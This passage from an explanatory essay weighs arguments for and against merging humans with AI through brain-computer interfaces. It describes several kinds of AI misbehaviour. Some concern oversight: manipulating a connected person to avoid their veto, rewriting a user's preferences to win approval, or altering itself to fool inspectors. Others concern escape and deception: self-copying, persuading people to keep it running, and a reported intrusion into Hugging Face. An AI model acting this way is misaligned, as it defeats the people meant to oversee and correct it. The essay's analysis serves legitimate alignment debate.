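The figures vary enough that "10 bits per second" is best read as an order of magnitude. Some of the variation comes from how the rates are calculated. The method used for the typist gives 13 bits per second for an English narrator speaking at 160 words per minute. That is a third of the table's figure for speech, probably because the two calculations allow for different amounts of predictability. But even the highest figure is only five times the typist's rate.

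Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-detecting cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, while a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10, as much as the whole person's behaviour. They cannot explain why so little sensory information reaches behaviour. People feel that their inner life is much richer than anything they can express, which Zheng and Meister call the "Musk illusion", after Musk's complaint that fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. A person could think or do any of about a thousand things at any moment, and this feels like having them all at once, although they happen one at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of a Neuralink implant, through which they predict his brain would communicate at about 10 bits per second.

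### Replies to the estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, Case Western Reserve University, 2025). His qualification matters more for controlling a robotic limb, which has to keep its balance and adjust its grip, than for instructing a chatbot, which is a conscious task. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

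Matt Angle of the implant maker Paradromics argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a device may have to record a great deal of brain activity to find one slow decision in it, just as a roadside camera needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate. Angle has a commercial interest in high data rates, but this reply is hard to dispute. Merge could therefore be right to want contact with far more neurons, even though its users might still send no more information than a typist does.

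Angle also argues that a task's information rate leaves out most of the experience. He imagines a fairground game in which a player shoots a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each choice takes one bit of information. Someone could play by telling a robot "left" or "right", but would miss the fun of throwing the ball. This is a good argument for restoring sight or movement, and it fits the word "experience" in Merge's mission, but it gives little support to the claim that a brain interface would help people use AI.

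The fullest reply is *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), which draws on existing research and reports no new experiment. Jiang separates three quantities that people call bandwidth: how much neural activity a device can record or stimulate, how many distinct brain states software can identify from the recording, and how much a person can choose, confirm and express. A large increase in the first may produce only a small increase in the third. Jiang expects substantial early gains, because a device can bypass damaged nerves, reduce the effort of moving and correct errors, but expects later progress to depend increasingly on how fast people form intentions.

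Jiang leaves open whether the mind contains a faster stream of plans that speech and typing never reveal, because all existing measurements come from people using their bodies. The speedcubing result suggests that any such stream isn't many times faster, at least for that kind of task. Jiang adds an evolutionary reason for doubt. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume while their main rhythms kept nearly the same timing, perhaps because muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals and the brain has to keep pace with them. In a brain that developed to run a body, intentions that arrive a thousand times faster than the body can act would have served little purpose.

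Sending information into the brain has its own limits. Blania wants AI to help people understand more, and Jiang accepts that stimulation might speed up learning. But copying a pianist's brain activity into a beginner would not produce a pianist, because the pattern would have to suit the beginner's hands, muscles and hearing. Jiang takes no position on whether a device could write facts or concepts directly into memory.

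These replies weaken the case for bandwidth but largely don't affect OpenAI's case for directness. They also reveal a problem with the argument that better AI makes a better interface more valuable. Ten bits are enough to choose among a thousand options, and an AI that knows its user well can offer a thousand good ones. Zheng and Meister make this point about a paralysed person's robot, which could act on a few spoken words if it predicted the most likely requests. As AI gets better at guessing what people want, they need to tell it less, and a microphone will be enough for longer. A brain interface would still be silent and hands-free, and it might convey images that are hard to put into words, but these benefits are narrower than the launch statements suggest.

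### Who acts when a model completes the thought

Altman's wish to think something and have ChatGPT respond assumes that the thought is finished before the AI receives it. Bashkansky imagines a case in 2027 where the thoughts are unfinished, and calls the forecast optimistic but highly plausible. In it, Bashkansky wears a headband while reviewing an AI agent's work and feels confused by the labels on a plot, annoyed by a paragraph and curious about some symbols. Conduit's model turns these "vague thoughts" into three polite, precise instructions and sends them to the agent automatically. Later, Bashkansky makes coffee and briefly thinks about lunch with a job candidate, and the agent starts updating a chart for the lunch.

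Nobody in this scene exceeds Zheng and Meister's limit. The first instruction is about 120 characters long, which a fast typist could enter in 12 seconds, and Bashkansky allows ten seconds for each thought. The device saves the user the work of composing the sentence. But being annoyed by a paragraph is different from asking someone to rewrite it, and in Bashkansky's story the model turns the annoyance into a request.

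Jiang argues that a decoded brain state becomes a person's own expression only once the person has selected, recognised and authorised it. The brain prepares words that the person never says and movements that it then cancels, and software may detect an emotion before the person is willing to admit to it. In law and everyday life, people are held responsible for what they meant to say, so a system that sends whatever it can decode would attribute to them things they never decided to express.

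The Bayesian method makes this harder. When the brain signal is weak, the output depends mostly on the language model's predictions, so the errors will tend towards what people usually say. Ordinary requests would probably come through well, but original thoughts would be more likely to come out as conventional ones. That would work against Blania's hope that the device will make people more imaginative.

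Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) have already measured part of the risk. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, they found that attempted speech and silent inner speech share a representation in the motor cortex, and that a speech interface could pick up parts of people's private inner speech while they counted. They also showed how to prevent this. In one design, which *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes, decoding begins only after the user thinks the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". This lets people decide when the device decodes their thoughts, but it doesn't let them check each sentence before the device sends it.

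At the reading speeds in Zheng and Meister's table, a person could check Bashkansky's 120-character instruction in about three or four seconds and then approve it, compared with 12 seconds to type it. Confirming the model's guesses would still be three times as fast as fast typing if they were usually right, though people in a hurry may approve a sentence that is only close to what they meant. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* raises the related worry that users who keep deferring to an algorithm will come to trust themselves less.

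The trade-off differs between the two ends of Norman's continuum. Angle objects that an AI copilot that takes over most of a movement makes its user a passenger, and he thinks disabled people should not have to settle for that permanently. For now, someone who cannot speak may reasonably accept a model's guesses, because the alternative is communicating at a few words per minute. A healthy person can already say what they mean, so a device that guesses for them has to be convenient enough to justify the loss of control.

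## The view that merging would protect people from superintelligence

Several prominent people in AI have argued that people who merge with machines could still shape events after superintelligence arrives. This would give a healthy person a more serious reason than convenience to connect their brain to a computer. The texts that launched Merge Labs don't include this argument, but Altman made a version of it in his 2017 essay, and Elon Musk began making a fuller one in 2016.

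The argument has four premises:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people and think far faster.
2. Whoever is much slower and less intelligent loses influence over what happens.
3. A fast enough link to the brain would make an AI part of the person using it.
4. An AI that is part of a person would act on what that person wants.

If all four premises hold, people with such links would keep steering the world, because the superintelligence would belong to them as their own reasoning does. The fourth is the hardest to defend, and supporters of merging often leave it unstated. Strad, a recent graduate who wrote about the merge on the Effective Altruism Forum, does state it, writing that the AI's motives would be "intrinsically tied to ours", more strongly than if programmers had written them in. Strad concedes that this is an intuition and asks whether a connection to a superintelligence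 would give anyone full control of it.

### Musk's argument

At the Code Conference in California, Musk compared future humans to house cats because he thought AI would leave people so far behind that it would treat them as pets (South China Morning Post, 2 June 2016). He proposed a "neural lace", a wireless brain-computer link that might enter through the jugular vein, avoiding skull surgery. According to Digital Trends, he said the best solution was perhaps "to have an AI layer" above two existing layers of the brain. These are the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and in drives such as hunger, and the cortex, which does much of the planning and reasoning.

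This comparison gives a reason to accept the fourth premise. The cortex reasons far better than the limbic system, yet much of its activity goes toward satisfying limbic drives such as hunger. If an AI had the same relationship to the cortex, it could be much smarter than the person and still work for them.

Musk explained why bandwidth matters in interviews for Wait But Why's 2017 essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He said that people typing with two thumbs are so slow that the AI "is just going to go by itself". The more the AI remains something "other", he said, "the more likely it is to turn on us", but with a tight enough connection "it would be you". The essay suggests that merged people would say "I got it" when their AI solved a problem, just as a hungry person says "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". Its writer understood this idea one night but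 couldn't explain it to a friend the next day, and never managed to grasp it for long.

Musk did not say how fast the link would need to be. According to Teslarati, he compared typing, at about 10 bits per second, with a computer that communicates at a trillion. A device a thousand times faster than typing would still leave the computer 100 million times faster than the person, and Zheng and Meister's estimates suggest that a person could not produce anywhere near 10,000 bits per second to send. When Wait But Why's writer pointed out that people would still think much more slowly than computers, Musk conceded that increasing bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". A faster link may help, but it might fall well short of making the AI part of the person, which the third premise requires.

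Musk also feared that a small group might monopolise AI. He said it would be fine if everyone came from Krypton, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem. OpenAI, which he and Altman had co-founded, was supposed to spread the work of building AI among many people. Neuralink would offer an AI extension to everyone who wanted one, creating "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" who would make decisions about the future together. In an interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*, he called this a "democratization of intelligence" that would stop governments and large corporations from keeping it to themselves.

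This political argument would work even if the AI never felt like part of anyone. It depends on most people having comparable devices and on who controls the AI they connect to. Wait But Why describes that AI as a customised system in the cloud, so whoever ran the servers would have a great deal of power over the people connected to it.

Musk was in a hurry because he did not want superintelligence to arrive long before the interface. He had rejected genetic enhancement as too slow, since a child takes twenty years to grow up. In 2017 he thought people without disabilities could use a brain interface in eight to ten years (2025 to 2027), depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in disabled people. Neuralink was still running clinical trials in the spring of 2026.

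### What Musk and Neuralink claim now

Musk still makes the argument. In August 2024 he described Neuralink's long-term goal as improving the symbiosis between AI and humans by letting people communicate a higher volume of information (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*). Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, described his plan to make more implants in 2026 as part of an effort to help humans keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry.

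Musk repeated the claim in court on 28 April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that he gave Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis". Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* presents his words alongside Neuralink's website, where the company promises to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs". The medical description is the accurate one for the present device, since patients in a clinical trial want to use a computer. Musk still hopes that later devices will achieve symbiosis.

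Musk had something to gain from talking about safety at the trial. He was accusing OpenAI of abandoning a charitable mission, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he had objected only after ChatGPT succeeded, according to ABP Live's *Elon Musk Tells Court AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. But he had been making much the same argument about merging for ten years, so the lawsuit does not explain why he makes it.

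Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports that in the same testimony Musk also compared AI to a very smart child, whom parents cannot control once it grows up but can teach to be honest and to care about humanity. An AI raised this way would remain separate from people but treat them well, so nobody would need a brain interface to be safe from it. By July 2026 he sounded more resigned. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) describes his attitude to AI's advance as philosophical acceptance.

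### Three claims in one argument

Teslarati quotes Musk as saying that a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to stop a powerful AI from acting against people's wishes. The usefulness problem is probably the fear he described to Wait But Why that people would be "effectively useless" beside AI. A device that solved one of these problems could still leave the other unsolved.

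Supporters of merging make three claims that are easy to confuse: that merging removes the motive for conflict between people and AI, that it lets people keep up with AI, and that it lets them supervise what AI does. Any of these could be true while the other two are false. A kind superintelligence would have no reason for conflict with people but could still leave them far behind, in a position like that of house cats. Musk told Wait But Why that this would be "a good outcome". People with excellent implants could keep pace with an AI that remained hostile to them. And a person could follow everything an AI did without having any power to stop it.

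### Removing the motive for conflict

Altman's 2017 essay depends on the claim that merging would protect people from superintelligence. Musk makes a version of the same claim because he thinks an AI that is "other", or separate from people, is more likely to turn on them. Both assume that an AI connected to a person would take on that person's aims.

The best support for that assumption came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who suggested to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the human brain might be an example of successful alignment. The brainstem carries desires that evolved in a very different environment, such as the wish for a successful mate. The cortex can work out what success means in a modern city, which the brainstem cannot, and it still pursues the brainstem's goal. This is Musk's comparison with a different pair of brain parts, and it describes something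 that happens in people.

Sutskever replied that nobody knows how evolution achieved it. A desire for food that smells good is easy to explain because smell is a chemical signal that the brain has a sensor for. Nearly everyone also cares about their standing in society, but the brain has no sensor for that and has to infer it from many pieces of information. He had considered whether evolution ties such desires to fixed places in the brain, but rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

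The brain is evidence that a simple system can direct a more intelligent one, but it does not give engineers a method they could copy. A faster connection would carry more signals between a person and an AI, but it would not supply whatever makes the cortex act on drives from the brainstem.

### Keeping up

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, that people might lose control of the world even if no AI set out to harm them. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant with technical expertise in every field, then the equivalent of a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. Each person would be like the chief executive of a vast organisation that works around the clock. These organisations would deal with one another in ways their owners could not follow in detail.

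Ball finds it hard to imagine how humans will "maintain our collective grasp on the world" without new technologies besides AI, and he believes one of them will be a faster merging of people and machines. He calls augmenting the brain "likely the only way" to keep up with the flood of information and invention. He doesn't expect governments to prevent it, because limiting software that anyone can copy would require surveillance and force worldwide.

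His model is writing, which changed how people think without surgery. Before writing, people couldn't go back over their thoughts on a page, so long chains of reasoning were very difficult. He focuses on devices worn outside the body and counts his own earphones, which filter the sounds around him, as an early step. He concedes that a better user interface might be enough. His argument is therefore weaker support for a company like Merge than it first appears, since a person could accept all of it without ever wanting a brain implant.

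Ball also admits that nobody knows whether such devices would let people keep pace with AI, and one of his examples gives reason to doubt it. Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to write it down, and the lack of this knowledge may be holding AI back. An AI with access to the brain could learn some of it. Merging would then speed up AI as well as people, and the gap might not close.

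Ball worries most about whether people could refuse to merge. He considers merging a personal decision and distrusts early regulation. But he thinks those who merge would outcompete those who do not, "perhaps comically so", and that governments will eventually have to protect the people who opt out. In his 2025 essay, Altman is less worried about people who choose not to plug in, but if Ball is right, they would be at a severe disadvantage.

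This competition is between people, which is different from keeping up with superintelligence. Olson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, said in 2025 that he wants to delay having children until Neuralink or a similar technology can increase their intelligence. Such a device might help a child compete with other children, but it would have to do vastly more for the child to match the systems Wang's team is trying to build, and it would not give those systems any reason to be kind to the child.

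### Supervising AI

Sutskever makes the most careful case for merging, though reluctantly. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, took part in briefly removing Altman as chief executive, and then founded Safe Superintelligence. His conversation with Patel appeared on 25 November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

Patel asked how a world with many very powerful AIs could remain safe. Sutskever answered that the first such systems needed to care about sentient life, and that if they did, things could go well "at least for quite some time". He was less sure about the long run, because political arrangements eventually stop working. He imagined everyone having an AI that earned money for them, argued for their interests in politics and sent them a short report. The person would say "Great, keep it up" but no longer take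 part in anything, which Sutskever called a precarious place to be.

"I don't like this solution, but it is a solution," he said, before proposing that people become "part-AI with some kind of Neuralink++". He said a person would then understand whatever their AI understood, because "the understanding is transmitted wholesale", and would be fully involved in any situation the AI was in. He ended by saying, "I think this is the answer to the equilibrium."

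In Sutskever's view, the first powerful AI systems must already care about people, and merging is a later step that keeps people involved as institutions change around them. Altman's 2025 essay also puts alignment first, but it doesn't claim that brain interfaces would protect people.

Sutskever's proposal requires much more of the technology than Altman's wish to think something and have ChatGPT respond. The device would have to put the AI's understanding into the person's head, so it could not be read-only. Wait But Why and the writer Ramez Naam described four levels of receiving knowledge. At the lowest, the answer to a question appears as text in the mind's eye. At the second, the person simply knows the fact a second later, as if remembering it. At the third, facts arrive so smoothly that the person cannot tell whether they came from memory or the cloud. At the highest, someone could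 download *Moby-Dick* and have opinions about its themes, as if they had read it. Sutskever's proposal needs the highest level, which Naam thought would take a very long time, if it ever happened.

Human attention is another limit. If each person had a thousand AI workers, as Ball imagines, a supervisor awake for 16 hours a day could give each worker less than a minute. Nobody could be fully involved in a thousand situations at once without a mind that worked very differently from a human one. A supervisor must also be able to refuse, but Sutskever describes how people would share in an AI's understanding without saying how they would overrule it.

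### Who has acted on the argument

Some of these people have built companies around merging, while others have only talked about it. Their claims differ as much as their commitments.

| Person | Involvement with brain interfaces | What merging is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Founded Neuralink | Prevent conflict, let people keep up and help control AI |
| Sam Altman | Co-founded Merge Labs and earlier invested in Neuralink | Prevent conflict (in 2017) |
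| Naomi Bashkansky | Works at Conduit | Make AI an extension of the person |
| Ray Kurzweil | Advises Subsense | Expand human abilities |
| Ilya Sutskever | Comment only | Keep people involved in what AI does |
| Alexandr Wang | Comment only | Increase his future children's intelligence |
| Dean Ball | Comment only | Let people keep up |

Bashkansky's move to Conduit is weak evidence that she sees merging as a safety measure, because the reasons NDTV Profit lists for it are mostly not about safety. It reports that she had spent 18 months on OpenAI's safety and alignment team when she resigned on 23 July 2026, and that she started at Conduit the next day. She believed Conduit could become "the general read and write company", worth more than $1 trillion. She also admired its co-founders, Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel, and found the research more open-ended than the work available at OpenAI.

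The safety argument appears in Bashkansky's account of the future. She quotes both Musk and Altman, and Musk's 2017 interview led one of Conduit's founders into neurotechnology. For 2035 she imagines an AI that is no longer "other" and feels like another limb. She calls this "a human-in-the-loop vision of the future", a phrase that normally means a person takes part in a system's decisions or approves them. In her scene from 2027, though, the system sends instructions without waiting for approval, so the person expresses wishes but checks little. She also writes that how superhuman life becomes by 2035 will depend on how superhuman society decides to make its AIs, so the headset does not settle the most important safety decision.

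Conduit is still far from any of this. Its model learns to predict text similar in meaning to what the person wrote during the recording. Bashkansky reports that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the hours of data, so going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 improves it by the same amount as going from 100 to 1,000. She compares the present stage to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and does not expect Conduit to begin work on writing to the brain until about 2030.

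Kurzweil's role is smaller. International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* reports that in 2026 he became "product and vision advisor" to Subsense, a Palo Alto company with $27 million in seed funding. Users would inhale nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Subsense has a non-working model of the cap, is testing parts of the technology in mice, and hopes to begin human trials as soon as 2027, probably for Parkinson's disease or epilepsy.

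Kurzweil's stated interest in Subsense was in increasing people's abilities. "Ultimately, we want to merge the smartphone with the brain," he said, because a separate device slows people down when they use AI. He did not present Subsense as a defence against superintelligence, and his own forecasts make it hard to see how it could provide that defence in time. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and the merge in 2045, which would leave about sixteen years in which AI was ahead and the interface was not ready, the situation Musk had founded Neuralink to avoid.

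## The view that merging leaves the alignment problem unsolved

Even if a brain interface arrived before superintelligence, it would protect people only if the AI it connected them to acted on their wishes. Critics of merging argue that connecting people to an AI cannot make it act this way, so researchers would first have to solve alignment by other means.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, discusses merging in *Human Compatible* (2019) as one of the quick fixes people propose when they hear that AI might escape human control. Another is to have people and AI work in teams. Russell likes that idea, but a team fails if its members have conflicting objectives, so somebody still has to align those objectives. He describes a merger as the extreme form of a team, with the hardware attached to the brain, and the person and the AI would still need aligned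 objectives.

Russell has more doubts about the goal than about the engineering. Scientists understand almost nothing about how the brain produces higher thought, but brains adapt, so people can learn to move a robot arm or hear through a cochlear implant without anyone fully decoding the signals. If humans needed brain surgery just to survive their own technology, though, he thinks "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". This objection is about priorities and would carry less weight against a device that required no surgery. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, reports his later warning that large technology companies are gambling with the future of the species.

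Russell's remark does not show that a merge would fail to protect people. Four more specific objections try to.

### A link gives the AI access to a brain

Discussions of AI risk often assume that a dangerous system would start out confined to computers and would need people or machines to act for it in the physical world. The pseudonymous writer niplav, who claims no expertise in either subject, argued in a 2021 forum post, *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, that a device that writes to the brain could remove that obstacle, because the AI could try to take control of the person directly. Restricting the link to a few bits and one small region of the brain would make it less useful and might still not make it safe. Humans have always had to resist manipulation through speech, but evolution probably gave neurons no defence against an adversary that stimulates them.

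An unaligned AI would also have a reason to manipulate a person connected to it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell explains that a machine can have a reason to resist being switched off without fearing death, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. A connected person who can overrule the AI is effectively another off switch. If a plan would score 100 points but the person has a 20 percent chance of vetoing it, which would reduce the score to zero, the expected score is 80. If manipulating the person lowers the score by 5 points but guarantees approval, the expected score rises to 95, so a system that simply maximises its score will manipulate the person.

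For this reason, niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser. How to specify such an AI exactly is an open problem. Today's language models may not be single-minded maximisers, so the argument may apply to them less directly. But any system that does better without interference has some incentive of this kind.

The simplest reply is to build a device that only reads from the brain. niplav accepts that this would prevent a direct takeover, though the AI would still learn about human psychology faster. Altman's tentative preference for a read-only device would therefore avoid the worst danger. But the safety arguments for merging mostly depend on writing to the brain. A read-only device could not provide the shared understanding Sutskever wants or the AI layer Musk wants.

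Another reply is that a superintelligence would not need an implant to take over a human mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that a system faster and smarter than a human could probably do so through text alone. If so, having an implant would add little to the danger. This weakens the case against implants, but it does not support the hope that they would make people safer.

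### The human part stays slow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it unlikely that brain interfaces would lead to superintelligence. A commenter on the 2014 forum post *A visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* quotes his reasoning from *Superintelligence* (2014). Implants can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, attention and memory. A severely disabled person might accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a large gain in return. Bostrom thought eyes, ears and hands could already provide most of the same benefits. He wrote that "We do not need to plug a fiber optic cable into our brains" to use the internet.

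Bostrom's deeper argument is that sending more data into the brain would do little to speed up thinking unless the machinery that processes it, which includes almost all of the brain, improved as well. The retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to interpreting them. Bostrom called the necessary upgrade a "whole brain prosthesis", which he considered another name for artificial general intelligence. Anyone who could build one could house it outside the body, which would make surgery unnecessary.

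As niplav points out, Bostrom asked whether interfaces could produce a superintelligence, and his chapter does not settle whether the result would be aligned. In a related argument, niplav says that a person with a brain interface can supervise AI in the same ways as a person at a keyboard, such as by inspecting it or giving it feedback, only faster. This gain is a fixed multiple, while AI keeps improving. If AI systems became twice as fast every year, an interface that made their supervisors ten times faster would lose its advantage in a little over three years, and one that made them a hundred times faster would lose it in less than seven.

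For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone. Now the human adds nothing, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He thinks other fields might have a similar period, but that it will have ended by the time anyone can merge with AI. He also distinguishes merging from having a brain interface. A calculator in the head would be little better than one in the hand, while a true merger would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be the person's own.

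Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, draws the same lesson from chess in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, his response to Altman's 2025 essay. He thinks doctors arguably already make some diagnoses worse by rejecting an AI's opinion.

But chess has fixed rules and a single measure of success. In politics or business, a person may contribute legal authority or a judgement about what is worth doing, and a faster machine doesn't make those useless. Governments could also require human approval for important decisions, which would stop fully automated rivals from winning because they are faster. But the protection would then come from the law, which could cover people with or without implants.

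Some supporters of merging would let the machine part grow. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) compares replacing parts of the brain with adding to it, and finds additions more promising as a response to AI because the brain's own limits affect them less. Trent McConaghy goes further in his slide presentation *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He imagines a silicon "co-brain" with at least a hundred times the brain's storage and computing power. As the connection gets faster, the silicon does more of the thinking, and eventually the person moves to silicon entirely. "It's all still you," he says. This would solve the problem of slowness, but a machine would by then be making nearly all the decisions, and the alignment problem would remain because its goals might no longer match the person's.

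A commenter on the 2014 forum post replies more modestly that hybrids would eventually become mostly or entirely machine, but might be ahead for a while and could use that time to develop safe AI. This is a better answer than McConaghy's because it needs only a temporary lead, but it also requires a powerful interface to arrive while people still have something to add. Present uses are far from that. *AI as IA* (2025) gives the example of devices that monitor brain waves to improve attention and emotional control.

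For McConaghy, merging ends in a mind with no biological part, which the philosopher Émile Torres calls extinction. In Truthdig, Torres describes Altman as a "pro-extinctionist", someone who wants posthumans to replace humanity, and argues that joining AI's species would end ours as surely as being killed by it. One reply is that gradual change need not be extinction if people choose it. McConaghy says that a bicycle or a keyboard already becomes part of the person using it, and Alexander would be most willing to accept successors that did not take over by force. Torres also takes "the merge" to mean uploading, although Altman defined it far more broadly and doesn't expect everyone to plug in. The charge of extinction is stronger if people can't choose freely, and Torres doubts that the billionaires who control superintelligence would offer everyone a place.

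### AI that is connected to nobody

A merge would affect only the systems that people merged with. Companies would presumably keep building AI that runs on servers and carries out tasks on its own, and that AI would also have to be safe. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not connected to anyone's brain. If 99 out of 100 superintelligent systems belonged to well-meaning people with implants, the remaining one could still do enormous harm.

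*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how this might happen. A system with badly aligned values could pursue goals that no human wants, copy itself across the internet like a virus, or persuade people to leave it running. The paper also quotes Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, in which she found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The objection to merging doesn't depend on the size of the risk, because connecting some AI systems to people does not by itself reduce the risk from those left unconnected.

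According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, those who expect a disaster generally believe that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible, because people could never regain control of it or change its goals. If they are right, a brain-computer interface finished a year later would not help.

Supporters can reply that merged people would police the rest. Musk hoped that billions of human-AI pairs would prevent any single power from dominating. This would work only if merged people could keep pace with an opponent that has no slow human part, and if defence were not much harder than attack. The pessimists in *The three main doctrines* think technology broadly favours the attacker, and they consider this a critical part of the danger.

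niplav mentions a bolder possibility. Brain interfaces might make some people so intelligent that they could avert the catastrophe with one decisive intervention, or that nobody would need superintelligent machines. Merging would then deal with unconnected AI too. But niplav expects that only a small group would gain such abilities at first and warns that its members might become "drunk with power". Everyone else would have to trust them, and companies would have to give up machines that might be cheaper and need no surgery.

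### A write channel could change what people want

Musk's idea of an AI that acts on its user's wishes assumes that those wishes remain the user's own. Social media feeds, Altman's example of misaligned AI, give a reason to doubt this because they can override people's long-term preferences even through an ordinary screen. Russell had already written in 2019 that feed algorithms learn to maximise clicks by manipulating people's preferences.

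The problem can be put in symbols. Let U(a, θ) be how strongly a person with preferences θ approves of an action a. A helpful AI takes the preferences as given and looks for the best action:

maximise U(a, θ) by choosing a

An AI that can change the person has more freedom:

maximise U(a, θ) by choosing both a and θ

Suppose someone would rate plan A 9 out of 10 and plan B 3. If the AI can alter that person's brain so that they rate plan B 10, it gets a higher score by doing so and carrying out plan B. The person's approval is then no longer evidence that the AI did what they originally wanted. People can steer an AI by approving or rejecting its actions only if it cannot tamper with their approval.

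*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) applies this concern to brain interfaces. An AI model optimized for speed or engagement might learn to nudge the user's moods or choices. Because much brain activity lies below awareness, the user might not notice, or might invent reasons for a choice the device had influenced. A device that both reads and stimulates the brain could also rewire brain circuits over time. These are predictions, based on AI systems that have found unintended ways to meet their objectives and on existing research into brain stimulation.

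A closer connection to an AI could make its influence harder to detect. Wait But Why's essay on Neuralink predicted that disagreeing with the AI layer would feel like an internal debate. If the AI won by manipulation, the person would think they had changed their own mind.

Changing what someone wants is not always wrong. Teachers, friends and therapists do it, and a person with an addiction might ask for a device that weakened the craving. Whether the change is acceptable depends on whether the person agrees to it and whose interests it serves. One reply is therefore to give the AI a fiduciary duty, the obligation a trustee has to put someone else's interests first. The law could impose that duty on the company, but an AI that kept to it even when it could score higher by breaking it would already be aligned with its user.

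A feed that serves its user's true preferences might still not be aligned in Altman's sense, which refers to what people want collectively. Mowshowitz imagines a feed that serves those preferences so well that it encourages too much use, or that doesn't push people enough towards making new friends. A merge would leave the same gap between individual and collective wants, because it would connect each AI to one person.

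### What brain data could contribute

Brain interfaces might help with alignment without anyone merging with an AI. An AI could show a person a set of possible outcomes, read how desirable each one seemed from the person's brain activity, and so learn what people value. An interface that let people follow an AI's reasoning in real time might also help them catch a dangerous plan early.

niplav considers both ideas and has doubts about each. The brain may not hold ultimate values separately from habits and intermediate goals, so there may be no clean signal to read. And an AI that understood its inspectors could alter itself so that their tools displayed something manipulative, such as signs that it was suffering. That could happen without a brain interface too.

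Better data would also solve only part of the problem. *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, a forum question from 2023, assumes that alignment is difficult because AI would struggle to understand human values. Russell sees a different difficulty, which is that a machine may correctly predict that its plan will cause problems for people and still carry it out, because its objective gives no weight to those problems.

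Merge co-founder Sumner Norman has worked on this question. He is a contact for *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a summary of a two-hour meeting of 16 researchers and specialists. The participants identified six ways neurotechnology might help with alignment, including collecting brain data on human values, using brain signals as a reward when training AI, and enhancing the people who do safety research. They judged that the approaches most likely to help would be the least feasible and take the longest.

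The exception was "cyborgism", which interleaves human and AI-generated thought and is the closest of the six to a merge. The workshop was looking for ways neurotechnology could help, but participants thought cyborgism would be difficult and slow, without a proportionate benefit for alignment. The summary also warns that an AI that could directly influence people's decisions might compromise their autonomy. These rankings are rough guesses, and one commenter objected that cyborgism includes software tools that companies could sell and improve quickly.

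In a comment on the workshop summary, Norman conceded that the next generation of interfaces might come too late for AGI, but thought it "worth developing with an eye toward alignment" because the work draws mostly on separate funding and expertise. This partly answers niplav's worry that brain interfaces would divert effort from more promising research, such as studying what happens inside AI models, but not the objection that people trying to make AI more powerful would use the same interfaces, so safety research might gain no advantage. After weighing the arguments, niplav raised the estimated value of brain-interface research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5 but remained sceptical.

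At least one other company, the consulting firm AE Studio, has been drawn to the idea. It originally planned to put its profits into brain interfaces that would enhance human agency, as Berg (2023) explains in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach*.

### Whether the singularity would be gentle

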